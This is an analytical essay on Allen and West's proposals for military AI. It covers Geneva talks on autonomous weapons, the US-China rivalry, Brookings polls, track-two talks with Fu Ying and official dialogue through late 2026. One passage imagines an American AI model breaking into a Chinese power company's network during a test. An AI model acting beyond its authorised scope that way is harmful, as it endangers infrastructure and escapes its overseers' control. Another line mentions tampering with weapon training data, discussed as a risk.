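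The draft is closer to Allen and West's position on nuclear weapons and testing. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. It would also set criteria for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon had asked Congress for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office responsible for those tests.

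On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had tried unsuccessfully to start negotiations on a rulebook. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

The Geneva talks include the major military powers, as Allen and West wanted, but they are held under a convention that works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a deal, as ABC News pointed out. Countries that want a stronger treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines. But they would risk the outcome Allen and West warned about, in which signatories restrain themselves and their rivals do not.

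Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass.

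The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly, and many of them could still have a human in the loop. But Allen and West wanted countries to agree on rules before AI became embedded in military planning. If both timetables hold, the American command will be operating before the experts in Geneva have to finish their draft.

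## How did they think the United States should deal with China on military AI?

West and Allen wanted the United States to both compete and negotiate with China. They thought it should spend more public money on AI research, make more data available and keep China from dominating the technology. Allen helped lead unofficial talks with Chinese experts from 2019, and in 2021 he and West called for treaties that included China.

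These two aims are in tension. Allen himself wrote of a "security dilemma," in which each country builds weapons because it fears the other's, and so gives the other more to fear. His main answer was that the two countries should agree on limits before their armed forces came to depend on AI.

### Money and data

In their 2018 report, West and Allen quoted Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the federal government invested only $1.1 billion in unclassified AI technology. They wrote that China and other leading countries spent far more. The report uses a figure of $150 billion for China in two different ways. One passage says China has a goal of "investing $150 billion in AI," and another says it plans to build a domestic industry "worth almost $150 billion" by 2030.

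The second version is right. In 2017, China's State Council set a target of 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, for the size of the core AI industry. Brookings repeated the mistake a few weeks after the report, when it wrote up one of West's polls and said China had "committed" the money.

The $150 billion is a target for the size of China's whole AI industry, which is roughly what its companies sell. China could reach it after spending much less, or spend that much and still miss it. Brockman's $1.1 billion is government research money, and it leaves out classified work and anything American companies spend. The ratio of 136 to 1 between these figures therefore doesn't compare the two countries' spending. The United States may well have needed to spend more, but these figures don't show it.

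West and Allen thought the United States was ahead on data because global ratings of openness ranked it eighth and China 93rd. They wanted a national data strategy that would give researchers better access to government and business data. That makes sense for medicine or traffic, but openness matters less for weapons, because a government can train AI on data it never publishes. West and Allen described such a case, the Chinese police program "Sharp Eyes", which combines video, purchases and travel records in one database. They also argued that civilian AI research can quickly move into the security sector. That is truer of algorithms than of data, since facial recognition software would still have to be trained on pictures of tanks to recognize them.

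### Do China and Russia worry less about ethics?

West and Allen were only partly right that China and Russia were "not nearly so mired" in the ethical debate over autonomous weapons. The same month they published this claim, China said at UN talks in Geneva that it wanted a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its official position was stricter than that of the United States, which did not support a ban.

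China's proposed ban was very narrow, however. It covered the use of these weapons but not their development, and it defined them so tightly that hardly any would qualify. A weapon had to operate without any human involvement, be impossible to stop after launch, and learn by itself. A drone that hunts tanks on its own would still be legal if it had an off switch. Russia fits West and Allen's description better because it opposed new rules altogether.

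West and Allen could also reply that they meant public debate, which is much freer in the United States than in China and can delay a weapons program. Official statements in Geneva can't show whether they are right about that.

NIPP (2026), a US defense think tank, goes further and dismisses China's support for limits as a trick. It argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law makes the United States comply. It says China also wants limits because it is behind in important areas such as foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other AI products. NIPP supports the first claim, which is about China's intentions, with analogies to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet nuclear arms control. The second claim is more plausible, but it doesn't imply bad faith. A country that is behind has an honest reason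 to want limits, because it would give up less than the leader would.

### The "space race" and its critics

Allen made the competitive case most forcefully in *The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 article he wrote with Husain for *Foreign Policy*. They recalled Lyndon Johnson's warning that whoever won the space race would control the Earth, and Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI would rule the world. They allowed that both men might have exaggerated, but feared that the United States might lose the AI race.

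Allen and Husain saw four American weaknesses. American researchers published discoveries before anyone had patented them, so rivals could copy the work. Export rules helped competitors win markets. China published more papers on deep learning and had better supercomputers, while the Trump administration proposed cutting the agencies that funded American research. China was also attracting better AI experts and buying American technology companies. They wanted faster patents, more research grants, more green cards for AI experts and a limited tax holiday for AI start-ups. The tax holiday might have helped companies like SparkCognition, where both men held positions, as the author note in the Gulf News reprint, *The next space race is artificial intelligence*, discloses.

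In 2017 they argued that the United States had delayed or refused drone sales to allies such as Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and then lost nearly all of those markets to Chinese exports and to drones the buyers developed themselves. Three years later, *Turning Point* recommended stronger export controls. The two positions can be consistent, since refusing an ally is different from refusing a rival. But a rival that can't buy American technology also has a reason to build its own. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips that it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

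In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre objected to the whole idea of an AI arms race. He thought the greater danger was that countries afraid of falling behind would rush unsafe systems into use. Suppose an army has a drone that needs another year of testing, and it hears that a rival is about to deploy something similar. It skips the testing, and the rival does the same when it finds out. Both now have drones that may attack the wrong vehicle, and neither has gained an advantage.

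The value of a lead is also uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that if armies can easily adapt commercial AI, military uses will spread quickly and the first country to develop them won't stay ahead for long. If adapting it is hard, the first movers will gain more, and countries that fail to keep up will lose more. Both could be true, depending on the weapon. Many countries can buy or build a small drone, but few could copy software that coordinates a fleet.

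The best reply to Scharre is that China will compete whatever Americans call the rivalry. CFR's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* points to China's policy of "military-civil fusion," under which one facility might test a self-driving car one week and a self-driving tank the next. It considers Chinese dominance likely unless the United States greatly increases its focus and funding. China has repeatedly denied that it wants a race, according to an article in China-US Focus, but the same article acknowledges that each side is speeding up its military investment because it fears falling behind.

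This reply justifies more research but not less testing. Most of what Allen and Husain asked for in 2017, such as grants and green cards, would not put an untested weapon on a battlefield. Scharre's objection applies much more to their 2021 call for the Defense Department to adopt AI early.

### West's two polls

A poll that West oversaw in August 2018 suggests that talk of a race also changes what the public will accept. Brookings asked 2,000 adult U.S. internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be developed "if we know adversaries already are developing them."

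| Answer | Developed for warfare | If adversaries already are |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | 30% | 45% |
| No | 39% | 25% |
| Don't know | 32% | 30% |

Almost all of the net change came from the "no" side, though supporters were still short of a majority. The questions also didn't distinguish between software that schedules truck repairs and a weapon that picks its own targets, so the poll is weak evidence of opinion on autonomous weapons in particular.

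The full list of results mistakenly gives 2% for "don't know" on the first question, which would make the answers add up to only 70%. The correct figure is 32%, as in the article's text.

Men made up 56% of the raw sample but 48% of the country's internet users, and people aged 18 to 24 made up 7% of the sample but 14% of internet users. Brookings weighted the answers by gender, age and region, so a reply from the youngest group counted about twice as much. The gender weighting matters because men were more supportive than women. Weighting can't correct for other differences, such as education or party. The 15-point rise is probably more reliable than either percentage alone, since an unusual sample would tend to affect both questions similarly.

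West's other poll, of 1,535 internet users in May 2018, used the same platform and weighting. When Brookings asked which country led in AI, 21% chose the United States, 19% Japan and 15% China. When it asked which would lead in ten years, 21% chose the United States, 20% China and 14% Japan. About a third did not know in either case. As a group, respondents expected China to overtake Japan and roughly catch up with the United States. The headline referred to "concern U.S. will fall behind China," but Brookings did not ask whether respondents were concerned.

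### The talks with Fu Ying

Allen's main effort at cooperation was a track-two dialogue, or talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. He helped lead it with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two sides held one-day meetings in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. They kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) each published an essay in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*.

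They discussed four topics:

- **Off-limits targets:** whether some targets or areas should be closed to AI-enabled weapons.
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how to keep these weapons from escalating a conflict by accident.
- **Off-limits data:** what data countries may use to train weapons, and whether they should agree not to corrupt each other's. An attacker could, for instance, tamper with training images so that a weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.
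- **International norms:** what part the two countries should play in writing them.

Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue.

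These points were fairly easy to accept because the Pentagon's own policy already used similar language about "appropriate" human judgment, and nobody had to give up a weapon. Three months later, Allen and West proposed a considerably stricter rule, that a person must make the final decision to strike. Fu also doubted that countries would agree on a total ban, and she thought the militarization of AI was "all but inevitable."

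The Chinese side suggested grading weapons by autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. A scale like this could help negotiators, who often mean different machines when they argue about "autonomous weapons". They could, for example, require a human to decide on each strike at the lower levels and ban weapons at the highest. But Fu's essay names the levels without defining them, and one drone might fit several, depending on the mode its operator selects. If countries restricted only the highest level, the scale would have the same weakness as China's proposed ban in Geneva.

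Allen stressed that the shared points reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments. The talks had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, four years after Allen left Brookings, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two institutions also produced three reports on AI terms, which may be useful because officials can't negotiate limits on "autonomy" if the word means different things in each language. It is hard to tell whether any of this influenced the later official talks.

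### Official talks since 2024

The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that it went badly. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. But Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu's center, called the meeting a "cautious but meaningful step."

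In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Allen and West had proposed a broader norm in 2021 that also covered the rest of nuclear command and control. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, then discussed AI and trade in New York on September 20, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). At a summit later that week, the two countries agreed to hold the dialogue's next round by November and agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that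 the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to use the term. But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI model broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, for example, Washington could warn Beijing so that Beijing didn't mistake the accident for an attack. But as of November 17, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

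Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. In China's published account, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but the account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It's unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

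Even if China confirms Bessent's version, much depends on what "involved" means. The understanding is close to what Allen and West asked for if a person must approve each strike, but if a person only has to launch a major operation, a general could order an offensive and let machines choose every target. Bessent's broader wording covers any military decision AI makes, so it would rule that out if taken literally, but neither government has said how much a person would have to do.

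### A treaty or an exchange of advice?

In July 2026 Brookings published advice from MacCarthy and Schonander that is nearly the opposite of the treaty proposal it had published in 2021. They argued that the new dialogue should not aim at arms control, a binding treaty or even shared norms. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test AI models for a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would then act on what it learned without waiting for the other to do the same. Brookings leaves such views to its authors, so this is a disagreement between writers, not a change in its policy.

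The modest approach avoids the need for verification that makes Allen and West's treaty so hard to enforce. If neither country gives anything up in exchange for the other's restraint, neither needs inspectors to check that restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 nuclear statement as a model because each leader wanted human control of nuclear weapons anyway.

But this only works where restraint is in a country's own interest. If Allen was right that waiting for a human decision puts an army at a disadvantage, neither country will wait unless the other does too, and sharing test methods won't change that. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the two governments could go further and set "red lines" on matters including military escalation by autonomous systems. They think this is too much to hope for in the next phase. Sun is similarly cautious about military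 talks and would build on the nuclear statement first, perhaps by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it.

MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about what the two governments can manage this year. The drawback of their approach is that it would delay red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Allen warned in 2020 that countries become less willing to give up AI weapons once they have paid for them and written them into their war plans.
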